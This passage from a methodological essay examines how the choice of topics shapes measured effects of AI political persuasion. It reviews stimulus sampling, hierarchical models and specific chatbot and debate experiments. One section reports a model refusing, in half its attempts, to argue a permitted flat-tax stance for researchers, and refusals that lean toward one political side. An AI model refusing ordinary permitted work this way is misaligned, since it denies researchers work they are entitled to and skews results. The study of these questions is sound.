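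The 59 advertising experiments provide even less evidence about topics, because all the advertisements were about who should become president, and more than half attacked Trump. Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment every week, testing many messages on many people, but in only one contest. Lynn Vavreck, one of the three researchers, later studied television advertising in US elections from 2000 to 2018 with two co-authors. According to The New Republic's *Do political ads even work?*, they found significantly larger effects in races below the top of the ticket, such as those for the House of Representatives. That study used polling and other data rather than randomly assigning people to watch advertisements, but it compared different contests, which the 2016 experiments could not do.

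Small average effects are also a problem because they leave little variation to detect. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the true effects on candidate ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, which is tiny on a five-point scale but larger than the average effect of 0.05. If the true effects followed a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, about a quarter of the advertisements would have moved ratings in the opposite direction from the one intended, and another quarter would have had more than twice the average effect.

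The implications for AI depend on whether the variation in effects grows with the average effect. If the variation stays at a few hundredths of a scale point, topics will hardly matter. If it grows in proportion, Hackenburg and colleagues' average of 9.4 points would come with a standard deviation of about 13, and the choice of topic could decide the result. Little evidence supports either assumption, since advertisements about one race are a poor guide to how the effects of conversations vary across issues. But the conclusion that effects differ little is much safer for thirty-second advertisements than for AI, which moves people many times further.

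### How much messages differ

A larger archive shows that messages do differ in how much they persuade. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. The experiments tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns or journals could not have distorted the results by releasing only the striking ones.

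Hewitt and colleagues found small differences in how well the advertisements persuaded people, but choosing a better advertisement could still change who wins a close election. Coppock and Tappin, the leading defenders of parallel persuasion, co-wrote the paper, so they do not claim that all messages work equally well. Hewitt and colleagues also found that common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted the results only weakly, and how well they did so varied with the context.

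Coppock could reply that his main claim still holds, because one advertisement may work better than another and still move both parties by similar amounts. He also reports the same broad pattern beyond the presidential race, in experiments on topics including immigration, free trade, drone strikes and income inequality. Where groups do differ, he would ask whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

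This is a good defence of parallel movement between groups, but it doesn't establish that effects are equal across issues. To test that, researchers would need to change the issue while keeping the format, the sample and the quality of the arguments the same. The studies in Coppock's collection mostly differ in several of these at once.

The weak predictions in Hewitt and colleagues' archive give some reason to doubt that anyone can tell in advance which topics people will be hard to persuade on, even from plausible predictors such as fame or partisanship. They also make it risky to assume that effects on an untested topic will resemble those on the one a researcher happened to choose.

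## The view that one topic cannot stand for the rest

When a chatbot changes people's attitudes only slightly on one topic, either the topic or the chatbot could be the reason. Adding participants won't show which, because the experiment still covers only one topic.

Some political scientists estimate how much persuasive effects differ between topics, rather than assuming in advance that the differences are large or that partisan topics are harder to persuade people on. They mainly want to know the typical effect, which is the average of the topic-specific effects over a whole population of topics. They also want to know the between-topic variation, which is the standard deviation of the true effects across those topics. A headline such as "AI shifts political opinions by 8 points" is a claim about the typical effect, but a single-topic study can't show how far the effect on its topic is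 from that average.

### One child and one adult

Psychologists ran into this problem when they studied whether jurors believe children less than adults. In the usual experiment, either a child or an adult gave the same scripted testimony on video, and participants rated how credible the witness was. Some studies found children less credible, some found no difference, and others found six- to eight-year-olds more credible than adults.

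Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, trace the contradiction to the number of witnesses. Each study had used only one or two witnesses of each age. Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven participants rate each witness. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier studies had only compared particular children with particular adults.

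The remedy is stimulus sampling, or using several examples of each category under study. Wells and Windschitl argue that without it, the functional sample size is one, however many participants take part. They emailed an invented study with this flaw to psychology students and faculty, and most of the 226 who replied missed the flaw unless the wording made it obvious.

On this view, an experiment on one topic can still measure persuasion on that topic. If the chatbot group and the control group both rate the minimum wage, comparing them gives a fair estimate of the effect on that issue. The problem arises when researchers compare topics. If an experiment finds a smaller effect on abortion than on scooter licensing, the difference may have another cause than polarization, because the two topics differ in many other ways. The experiment includes only one polarized topic, so its functional sample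 size is one for a claim about polarized topics in general.

Using several examples doesn't help much if every researcher uses the same ones. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* describes the case of the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. Nearly all the research on it used a single set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

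### Nine foreign-policy issues

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they study cues from politicians and experts. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2017) reports one experiment on nine foreign-policy issues, with about 2,000 Americans in 2012. A control group read a short description of each issue. Three other groups also read a recommendation, attributed to unnamed experts, Democratic experts or Republican experts.

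The table shows how many percentage points the version with unnamed experts added to the share of people who agreed with the recommendation. The party gap is the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' agreement in the control group.

| Issue | Party gap | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to China's currency policy | 5 | 23 | 16 |
| Using the World Trade Organization's dispute system | 5 | 16 | 23 |
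| Military intervention in Syria | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Shifting naval forces towards China | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Accepting rulings on investment disputes | 26 | 11 | 4 |
| Reducing the military's use of fossil fuels | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| Joining the International Criminal Court | 29 | 12 | 27 |
| Airstrikes on Iran's nuclear program | 38 | 3 | 5 |
| Cap and trade for greenhouse gases | 41 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over the nine issues, the message moved both parties by about 10 points, much as Coppock would predict. But the effect on each party ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the issue. Each group contained only about 200 people from each party, and half as many on investment disputes, so single estimates could be several points off, but that error is too small to explain the whole range. Expert information appeared to move everybody on the World Trade Organization and nobody on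 cap and trade, so a researcher who had tested only one of these issues would have drawn a misleading general conclusion.

Guisinger and Saunders attribute the pattern to the gap between the parties and the share of people who don't yet agree with the experts. On the military's use of fossil fuels, for example, 78% of Democrats in the control group already agreed, which left few of them to persuade. The two issues with the widest party gaps had the smallest effects, which supports the view that people are harder to persuade on partisan issues. The International Criminal Court fits that view less well, since it had the third-widest gap and the largest effect on Republicans. The parties hardly differed on Syria, yet Republicans barely moved, perhaps because both parties' supporters were tired of war. Nine issues are too few to settle the question, particularly since the researchers chose them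 all.

The choice of issues can hide such a pattern completely. Guisinger and Saunders point out that some researchers pick issues on which opinion has room to move, and so miss those on which it has hardened. Others leave out issues the public knows little about. One earlier team dropped the World Trade Organization for that reason, although it turned out to be one of the issues where expert information worked best.

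### Drawing policies from a polling archive

Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, describe a method in which researchers do not pick the individual topics themselves. They define a population of topics, draw many of them at random and run the same experiment on each.

To build their population of policies, they searched the 2016 polls in the Roper database, a large archive of opinion polls, for questions with wording such as "favor or oppose". They counted differently worded questions about the same policy once, then drew 48 policies at random. The treatment was a party cue. On marijuana, for example, treated respondents read that Democrats were more likely to favour legalization and Republicans more likely to oppose it, then gave their own opinion. Untreated respondents gave their opinion without the cue.

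The researchers decided themselves which party favoured each policy, so they checked their decisions against the views of untreated respondents. Democrats and Republicans differed clearly in the expected direction on 77% of the policies, and did not differ clearly in either direction on the rest.

They analysed the results with a hierarchical model, which estimates all the topics together. Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, a conference talk, write it roughly as follows:

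answer on topic j = αⱼ + δⱼ × T + individual error

T is 1 for people who saw the cue and 0 for everyone else. For topic j, αⱼ is the average answer without the cue and δⱼ is the effect of the cue. In the model, the values of δⱼ follow a bell curve centred on the typical effect, and the curve's standard deviation is the between-topic variation.

The model also moves each topic's estimate towards the average, and it moves noisier estimates proportionally further. Suppose the average effect is 6 points, the standard deviation between topics is 3, and one topic shows an effect of 12 with a standard error of 4. The model keeps 3² / (3² + 4²), or 36%, of that topic's distance from the average, which gives an estimate of about 8. With a standard error of 1, it would keep 90% of the distance, and the estimate would stay above 11. This reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real feature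 of the topic.

Clifford and colleagues found that the effect of a cue varied considerably and predictably between policies. Among other features, they estimated how aware people already were of the parties' positions on each policy. If pretreatment matters, effects should be larger on policies where awareness is low.

Ben Tappin, who also worked on the British chatbot experiments, examined how much of the disagreement between published studies of party elite cues could come from their choice of issue. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2023), he reanalyzed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that the variation between issues was plausibly one-third to two-thirds the size of the variation between published studies. For instance, if the published effects had a standard deviation of 9 points, changing only the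 issue might produce a standard deviation of 3 to 6 points.

When two cue studies disagree, the choice of issue may well be the cause, though samples, wording and other parts of the design still matter. Theories of why cues work better in some contexts have had less success. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, describe mixed results from earlier tests of the idea that people rely on cues when they lack information or don't think hard.

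### How far off a single topic can be

Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculate how often a single-topic study would mislead someone who read it as evidence about topics in general. They imagine an experiment with N participants, split evenly between treatment and control groups. The standard deviation of answers within each group is σ_y.

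Each group has N/2 people, so the variance of its average is 2σ_y²/N. The variance of the difference between the two averages is twice that, and its square root is the usual standard error:

usual standard error = √(4σ_y²/N) = 2σ_y/√N

This measures how far the luck of random assignment is likely to push the estimate away from the true effect on that topic. It leaves out the chance that the topic itself is unusual. If the researcher picks the topic at random, that second error has a standard deviation of σ_ψ (sigma psi), the between-topic variation. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

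full standard error = √(4σ_y²/N + σ_ψ²)

The party-cue experiment gave σ_y = 1.87 and σ_ψ = 0.18 on a seven-point scale. That scale runs over six steps, so 0.18 is equivalent to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Tappin's experiment gave almost the same values. With 1,000 participants:

usual standard error = 2 × 1.87 / √1,000 = 0.118

full standard error = √(0.118² + 0.18²) = 0.215

The usual standard error is about 55% of the full one, so the published 95% confidence interval is only about 55% as wide as it should be. It extends about 1.08 full standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Since 72% of a bell curve lies within 1.08 standard errors of its centre, the interval contains the typical effect 72% of the time instead of 95%.

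Errors about direction also become more common. If the typical effect were zero, only 2.5% of studies should find a clearly positive effect by chance, but 14% of studies that each use one random topic would find one.

Clifford and Rainey repeat the calculation for other sample sizes. The last column of the table is for a researcher who deliberately picks a topic with a large effect.

| Participants | Width of interval, as a share of what it should be | Contains typical effect: random topic | Contains typical effect: topic picked for a large effect |
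|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 72% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 51% | 25% |

Larger single-topic studies overstate their precision more, because adding participants shrinks the error from random assignment but not the error from the choice of topic. Going from 1,000 participants to 3,000 cuts the usual standard error, which counts only the first kind of error, by 42%, but cuts the full standard error, which counts both, by only 11%. The estimate still gets slightly closer to the typical effect on average. Clifford and Rainey warn against concluding that small samples are better, since a precise estimate for one topic is useful to anyone who later combines estimates from many topics.

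AI persuasion studies often also gain precision by adjusting for each person's initial rating. This is good practice, but like adding participants, it narrows the interval and so makes it less likely to contain the typical effect across topics. If the adjustment halved σ_y in the example, an interval from 1,000 people on one random topic would contain the typical effect only about 46% of the time.

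All these figures come from party cues and depend on σ_ψ. The effects of a chatbot's arguments could vary less between topics, or much more. If σ_ψ were equivalent to 1 point on the 0–100 scale instead of 3, the interval from 1,000 people would contain the typical effect 92% of the time, and one randomly chosen topic would serve almost as well as many. If it were 6 points, the interval would contain the typical effect 46% of the time. Researchers who expect people to move by similar amounts whatever the topic are assuming that σ_ψ is small, which an experiment on a single topic can't test.

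### Picking a topic because it works

Researchers rarely pick topics at random. Clifford and Rainey mention one study of party cues that used issues people had weak prior beliefs about, and another that used food irradiation because few people knew much about it and the parties had taken no clear stand. Such choices make an effect easier to detect.

Clifford and Rainey suppose that a study uses a topic whose effect is one standard deviation above average, larger than about 84% of topics. The study's confidence interval has the right width for that topic's effect but is centered, on average, 0.18 above the typical effect. With 1,000 participants, the interval extends 0.23 on each side of the estimate, usually far enough to include the typical effect. With 3,000, it extends only 0.13, so it includes the typical effect 25% of the time, and nearly all the misses are overestimates.

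A study of a single topic can also find an effect when the average effect across topics is zero. With 1,000 participants, about a third of such studies would find a clearly positive effect, and it would be wrong to take any of them as evidence of a positive average effect across topics.

### When one topic is enough

Clifford and Rainey nevertheless defend single-topic studies as an efficient first test. Other things equal, if the effect on a topic is twice the typical size, researchers need only a quarter as many participants to detect it. They can also avoid topics on which pretreatment would shrink the effect. Once several careful studies have shown that an effect exists, studying many topics makes more sense than running another single-topic study.

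The defence works for the question of whether an effect can happen at all. Extending the answer to other topics also requires assuming that effects point the same way on most of them. This assumption looks fairly safe for arguments and evidence, because Guess and Coppock, and Wood and Porter, rarely found people moving away from a message. It is riskier for messages with a party label. When Guisinger and Saunders attributed the case for cap and trade to Republican experts, agreement rose by 11 points among Republicans and fell by 11 among Democrats.

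Even where the direction is safe to assume, the size of the effect on one topic may be badly wrong for another.

### What an average can hide

Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, thinks the advocates of sampling are pursuing the wrong goal. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), he argues that researchers should choose examples that help them check whether an effect occurs for the reason they propose. Five to ten well-chosen examples can be plenty for this, and he cares more about how consistent their results are than about the average.

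He reanalyses a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone else's secret misdeed. The study used 20 pairs of stories, with the misdeed intentional in one version and unintentional in the other. The averages differed clearly, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect individually. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either deliberately because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to get him help, which has little to do with punishing intentional wrongdoing.

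The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a chatbot moves people 15 points on each of ten obscure topics and 1 point on each of ten famous ones. The average effect is 8 points, which is 7 points off for every topic. A hierarchical model would also describe these topics badly, because it relies on the assumption that most effects lie near the average, which Simonsohn objects to.

Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, partly answer this objection by recommending that researchers report the standard deviation across topics, the effect on each topic, and perhaps how the effects vary with features of the topics. They also offer a way to estimate the typical effect without assuming that the effects follow a bell curve. The remaining disagreement is mostly about purpose. A random sample of topics is better for measuring how much AI persuades people in general,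 while a small set chosen to rule out rival explanations may be better for finding out why it does.

A random sample of topics is also limited by the list it is drawn from. Pollsters tend to ask about policies that are in the news, so the Roper database would seldom include a topic like the licensing of electric scooters. The list also changes over time. Of the 48 policies that Clifford and colleagues drew from the 2016 polls, 40% appeared again in 2019. They regard this as considerable stability, but more than half the policies had still dropped out within three years. The same AI could have a different typical effect if the topics came from a list of the policies that candidates argue about in a campaign, or of the questions that people bring to chatbots.

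## How AI persuasion studies have chosen their topics, and which way each choice pushes the result

Few researchers who test AI persuasion have picked their topics at random. Most chose them for a practical reason, such as making sure that attitudes had room to change. That reason often shows whether a result is likely to overstate or understate the typical effect.

### Unsettled questions

In an early test of AI persuasion, published by Anthropic in April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a claim, gave them a short argument for it written by a human or an AI, and then asked them again. The researchers preferred emerging issues, such as rules for moderating online content, because they expected people's views on these to be less settled than on familiar partisan disputes.

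If Durmus and colleagues were right that people change their minds more easily on the topics they chose, their results overstate how far similar arguments would move people on abortion. But they mainly wanted to compare AI models with each other and with human writers, and that takes fewer participants when the effects are larger. If every effect were a tenth as large, the same comparison would need about 100 times as many participants.

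In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral, without telling them which. The researchers criticized earlier experiments for using fictional or impersonal tasks, which may make people easier to influence because their own values are not involved. Yet some of the study's topics were policies that few participants knew, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage.

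People who have never heard of covenant marriage may have values that bear on it, but they have no opinion to defend, and most of what they know about it by the end of the conversation comes from the chatbot. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen when voters ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar ballot item, but a poor one to what happens when they argue with it about gun control.

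In a second task, participants divided a city's budget among familiar services such as schools and public safety, and the biased chatbots influenced those decisions too. The two tasks used different measures, so they can't show whether people were easier to influence on the unfamiliar policies.

### Famous issues and people who already disagree

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) deliberately began with immigration and the minimum wage, two issues that people have heard argued for years. If people resist persuasion on prominent issues, the results would understate the typical effect. The chatbots argued for immigration and against the minimum wage, so one stance was liberal and the other conservative. Because the issue and the political side changed together, a difference between the two results could come from either.

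A study can also select its participants by what they think of the topic. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 experiment with 2,144 Americans, used six questions about economic policy. It gave each person a question on which they disagreed with most academic economists, and GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view.

Two features of this design probably increase the measured effect. Every participant initially opposed the chatbot's position, and in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, opponents moved much further than the average participant. The chatbot also always argued the side that most experts support, so it should have had good evidence to draw on. It might have done worse at persuading people who agreed with economists to take the opposite view. Some groups in the experiment read a warning that the chatbot was politically biased,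 but neither feature would create a false difference between groups, because all of them were selected in the same way.

### Ten stances with moderate support

Hackenburg and colleagues used two sets of topics in their British experiments. For the first, they took ten stances from YouGov polls, aiming for a variety of policy areas, a balance between left and right, and moderate public support.

Four of the ten topics, including reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050, lean towards Labour, Britain's main left-wing party. Four others, including reducing immigration and letting the police use live facial recognition in public, lean towards the Conservatives. The other two, on high-speed rail and on building houses on poor-quality protected land, have no clear lean. Several of the ten were prominent partisan disputes, so the researchers did not avoid hard topics.

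Using only stances with moderate support can raise or lower the average effect. Leaving out very popular stances raises it, because people have little room to move on them, while leaving out very unpopular ones may lower it.

The wording of the stances may also matter. All four Labour-leaning stances mention a drawback, such as higher costs for food, fuel and housing for net zero. None of the four Conservative-leaning stances does, and the one on immigration includes a reason in its favour, that public services need to meet demand. Mentioning a drawback can lower support for a popular policy to a moderate level. But because the two groups of stances differ in wording as well as politics, the set is unsuitable for testing whether left-wing or right-wing stances are easier to argue for.

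### A pool of 697 stances

Hackenburg and colleagues used a much larger second set for most of their conversations. They built it partly from YouGov's list of topics and partly by having GPT-4o write stances.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Topics on YouGov's website | 611 |
| Topics left after GPT-4o removed unsuitable ones | 384 |
| Stances that GPT-4o wrote for 15 policy areas | 360 |
| Both parts together | 744 |
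| Stances left after the researchers checked them by hand | 697 |

With the original ten, this makes 707. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same counts in their July 2025 preprint as in the published version.

GPT-4o removed three kinds of YouGov topic: those with little bearing on current British politics, those that named individual people, and those too specific to Britain to mean anything in, say, the United States. Leaving out named people probably matters most, because it excludes questions about party leaders and candidates, on which campaigns have had the most trouble persuading voters. If party loyalty explains that difficulty, the average effect across the pool overstates what a chatbot could do in a contest between candidates.

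The rule about British topics may have had less effect because it did not apply to the 360 stances that GPT-4o wrote. The researchers named 15 policy areas, and GPT-4o divided each into six sub-topics, such as council tax and voter ID requirements, then wrote two left-leaning and two right-leaning stances on each sub-topic. This gave every policy area the same weight in this part of the pool, so utilities count as much as immigration, although voters may care far more about immigration.

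Hackenburg and colleagues' pool contains more left-leaning than right-leaning stances, although they describe it as politically balanced. By their classification, 49% of the 697 stances lean Labour, 31% lean Conservative, and the rest are neutral or have support from both sides. GPT-4o's stances were meant to be evenly split, so the extra left-leaning stances probably come from the YouGov topics. The imbalance would bias the average effect only if one side's stances were easier to argue for.

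The 9.4-point average persuasion effect seems to come entirely from this pool of hundreds of topics, since the researchers left out the conversations about the original ten stances when they calculated it. In the same set of conversations, the average among people who initially disagreed was 15.2 points. A study that recruited only such people could therefore report an effect about 60% larger without using a better AI or easier topics.

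One comparison suggests that the choice between the two sets made little difference. In the first study, among participants who also answered the follow-up survey a month later, GPT-4o moved people an average of 8.8 points on the ten stances the researchers chose by hand and 9.0 points on the larger pool of hundreds.

This is reassuring for anyone who uses a small, varied set of topics with moderate support. But the ten topics may still have had different effects, because large and small effects can cancel out in an average, and another ten might not have come as close to the pool's average. If true effects varied between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of ten random topics would typically miss the pool's average by about 1 point (3 divided by √10), compared with 3 points for a single topic.

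### Choosing topics that worked before

Some researchers choose topics on which an earlier experiment had persuaded people. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) tests whether larger language models write more persuasive messages. Its ten stances on American political issues came from an earlier experiment, partly because that experiment had shown that people could be "measurably persuaded" on them. The stances covered both more and less polarized topics, and average support for them within each party was moderate.

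Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) applied this approach to 60 topics in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They tested whether telling people about a chatbot makes it less persuasive, and a warning can't reduce an effect that is already zero. They therefore searched the pool built by Hackenburg and colleagues for stances with large estimated effects. They count 688 stances in the pool, rather than 697.

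The researchers took four stances from each of the 15 policy areas: the Labour-leaning stance and the Conservative-leaning stance with the best results, then the two best of the rest, whatever their politics. They slightly marked down stances that nearly everyone supported or opposed, and stances worded almost the same as another. The final set had 27 Conservative-leaning stances, 23 Labour-leaning ones and ten others.

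In the original data, the estimated effects for these stances ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 points. Even the lowest was at the 66th percentile of the pool. Taking four stances from every area kept the set varied but meant including some with lower estimates. Choosing the 60 highest estimates regardless of area would have left out 21 of these stances.

In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of these stances with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One group saw no label, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw both that label and the instructions telling the chatbot to change their opinion. Average support rose by 12.6 points in the group without a label, 13.1 points in the group with only the label, and 6.3 points in the group that saw both the label and the instructions.

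All three groups discussed topics from the same set, so topic choice can't explain why the groups differed, but it could affect how much they differed. For example, if disclosing the instructions halves a chatbot's effect, it would remove 6 points on a topic where the chatbot moves people 12 points, but 2 points on a topic where it moves them 4.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked this by splitting their 60 topics in half according to how persuadable they expected people to be on each. Compared with no label, disclosing the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the topics where they expected people to be less persuadable and by 7.6 points on the others, so the result doesn't depend on the few topics with the highest estimates. But the difference between the halves could be due to chance, so the check can't show whether disclosure removes a fixed number of points or a fixed share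 of the effect. Both halves also come from roughly the top third of the pool, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that their findings apply only to issues on which AI persuasion occurs.

### Why the best topics do worse the second time

A topic can have a high estimate because people change their views on it easily, or because the people who happened to discuss it changed their views more than others would have. Choosing the topics with the highest estimates selects for both, so a new experiment on those topics will tend to find smaller effects than the estimates.

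If a chatbot's true effect were 8 points on each of 100 topics, and each estimate were off by chance with a standard error of 2 points, the ten highest estimates would average about 11.5 points. If researchers tested those ten topics again on new people, the average should fall back to about 8, even though neither the chatbot nor the public had changed.

Real topics differ, so only part of the advantage disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded about 91,000 persuasive conversations, about 22,000 of them on the original ten stances. That leaves roughly 100 for each stance in the larger pool. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, people's final ratings varied by about 19 points around the value predicted from their first rating and the topic. With a similar spread, the average of 100 people would have a standard error of about 2 points (19 divided by √100), before counting any error in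 the comparison group.

Suppose the true effects in the pool average 9 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and one topic has an estimate of 17 with a standard error of 2. A hierarchical model like the one Clifford and colleagues used would keep 3² / (3² + 2²), or 69%, of the topic's 8-point distance from the average, and so estimate its true effect at about 14.5. That is still far above average, but about 2.5 points of the original estimate were probably luck.

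The standard deviation of 3 is an assumption. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a standard deviation of 2.6 points across their 60 topics, after adjusting for initial attitudes. That is only a rough guide, because everyone in their experiment talked with the persuasive chatbot, and attitudes on some topics may drift more than on others without any argument. The variation could also be larger across the whole pool of topics, since they left out those with low estimates.

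Researchers can avoid being misled by luck if they use one set of data to choose what to measure and another to measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when looking for the most persuasive combination of AI model, training and instructions. They used part of their data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured an effect of 15.9 points in conversations they had not used to make the prediction. Averaging the conversations after which people moved furthest would have given a much larger number, but one of little use for predicting the effect of new conversations.

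### Why 12.6 points can't be compared with 9.4

The 2026 headline number is about a third higher than the 2025 one, but the experiments differed in at least five ways, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI became more persuasive.

| | 9.4 points | 12.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The pool of 697 stances | 60 stances with high earlier estimates |
| AI | A mixture of models, some of them small | GPT-5.6 Terra |
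| Instructions | Mostly eight different strategies | The most successful strategy only |
| Conversation | Two to ten turns | Two to six turns |
| Measure | Persuasion effect | Pre-post shift |

The easier topics and better instructions should raise the later result. The newer model probably raises it too, while the shorter conversations may lower it. The different measure could raise or lower it.

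Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group saw no label but still talked with the persuasive chatbot, so the term "control group" could mislead readers about what the study measured. The experiment can isolate the effect of a label, but not the effect of the conversation itself. If ratings would have risen or fallen by 2 points without any argument, the persuasion effect would be 10.6 or 14.6 points, respectively.

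The March 2025 version of GPT-4o is a better comparison than the average of all the models, because it was already among the best persuaders tested. Its persuasion effect was 11.8 points on the unselected pool, averaged over all eight strategies. A newer model's 12.6 points, with the best strategy and favourable topics, is not impressive by comparison. This does not show that AI persuasion has stopped improving, because the shorter conversations and the missing comparison group could be hiding a real gain.

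### Letting the human experts choose

When a study compares an AI with human persuaders, a topic on which everyone is easy to persuade raises both scores, so it doesn't necessarily favour either side. But one that suits the skills of one side can determine which scores higher.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give the humans this advantage. Each of their 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a big international debating tournament. The debaters discussed and voted on which British policy stances they could argue most persuasively, then spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The other human groups and the AI argued for the same ten stances in text conversations with members of the public.

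| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These are true persuasion effects, because the researchers compared each group with people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaded even the people who had chosen the topic themselves.

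If the debaters knew their strengths, their choice of topics should have narrowed the AI's lead, and that lead would be larger on other topics. This makes the main finding more convincing, since the most obvious bias works against it. But the debaters may have been poor at predicting which topics they would do well on. Hewitt and colleagues found that common theories about what makes a campaign advertisement persuasive predicted results only weakly, and predicting one's own success in conversation may be no easier. If so, the vote would have given the debaters little advantage.

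The vote could even have widened the AI's lead. Suppose an AI is always one and a half times as persuasive as a debater. On a topic where people are hard to persuade, the debater might move them 4 points and the AI 6, a lead of 2 points. On an easier topic, the scores might be 8 and 12, a lead of 4. Debaters who looked for easier topics would then double the AI's lead without changing the ratio between the scores. In the actual contest, the AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters (12.9 against 8.3 points). Reporting this ratio along with the lead would make it easier to compare contests that used different topics.

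The AI's lead over human persuaders also varied across the ten stances, from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Some of this variation is due to chance, but the researchers found a clear AI lead on every stance. With only one topic, they would probably still have found that the AI was more persuasive, but its lead could have been three times as large on one topic as on another.

The choice of stances also affects comparisons between the human groups. The debaters chose their own stances and had three weeks to prepare. The canvassers were assigned the same stances a week in advance, so their lower score doesn't show that canvassers are worse persuaders than debaters.

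In a separate fundraising experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues again chose a topic that should have helped the human canvassers. The charity was Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. After each conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked with the AI still gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with a canvasser.

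### Topics an AI refuses to argue

The AI can also affect which topics a study covers. Developers train many models to decline some requests, and a model may refuse when asked to promote a policy. Researchers who look only at average attitudes may never notice these refusals.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found such a case before their main experiment. They had GPT-5.6 Terra write five opening messages for each of their 60 stances and ten for any stance that caused trouble. One stance supported a flat income tax even if it led to higher taxes for people on lower incomes. The model refused to argue for it in five of ten attempts and offered a neutral comparison of tax systems instead.

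The researchers changed the wording so that "some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", and the model then argued for the stance all ten times. The new wording describes a milder drawback, which may also make the policy easier for people to accept. A small change made to get an AI to cooperate can change what participants are judging. In the main experiment, the model refused at the start of five of the 1,500 conversations, too few to affect the average noticeably.

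Refusals by the chatbot could have substantially lowered the measured effect for the flat tax alone. Suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points when it argues for a policy and not at all when it refuses. If it refuses half the time, the average effect on that topic will be 6 points. Half the participants would have heard no argument, but a researcher who hadn't read the conversations might attribute the smaller effect to unusually firm views on taxation.

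Dropping the topic would avoid this mistake, but models are probably more likely to refuse stances that seem harmful or very divisive, so the study would be left with too many mild ones. If people are harder to persuade on divisive issues, its average effect would then be too high. Having an AI write the stances, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for about half of their pool, may skew the pool in the same way, because a model may not propose stances that it would refuse to argue for.

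Refusals can also favour one political side. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked language models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 45 political topics. The models refused more often when asked for the harms of Biden's policies or the benefits of Trump's. If a researcher started with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing stances and kept only those that such a model would argue for, the remaining set could lean left.

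Refusals also affect comparisons between models. If one model argues for every stance and another refuses a tenth of them, the second will look less persuasive even if its arguments are just as good. Those refusals should be counted when estimating what happens if a campaign uses the model as sold, but counting them would understate how well the model can argue once someone finds a wording it accepts.

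## Whether AI persuades less on polarized contests than on less partisan questions

If party loyalty makes people resist persuasion, a chatbot should move them much less in a bitter partisan contest than on an ordinary policy question. Similar effects on both would suggest that party loyalty makes little difference. Comparing a few contests may not be enough to tell, because contests that differ in partisanship usually differ in other ways too.

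Much of the evidence comes from four experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Three were about national elections and the fourth about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

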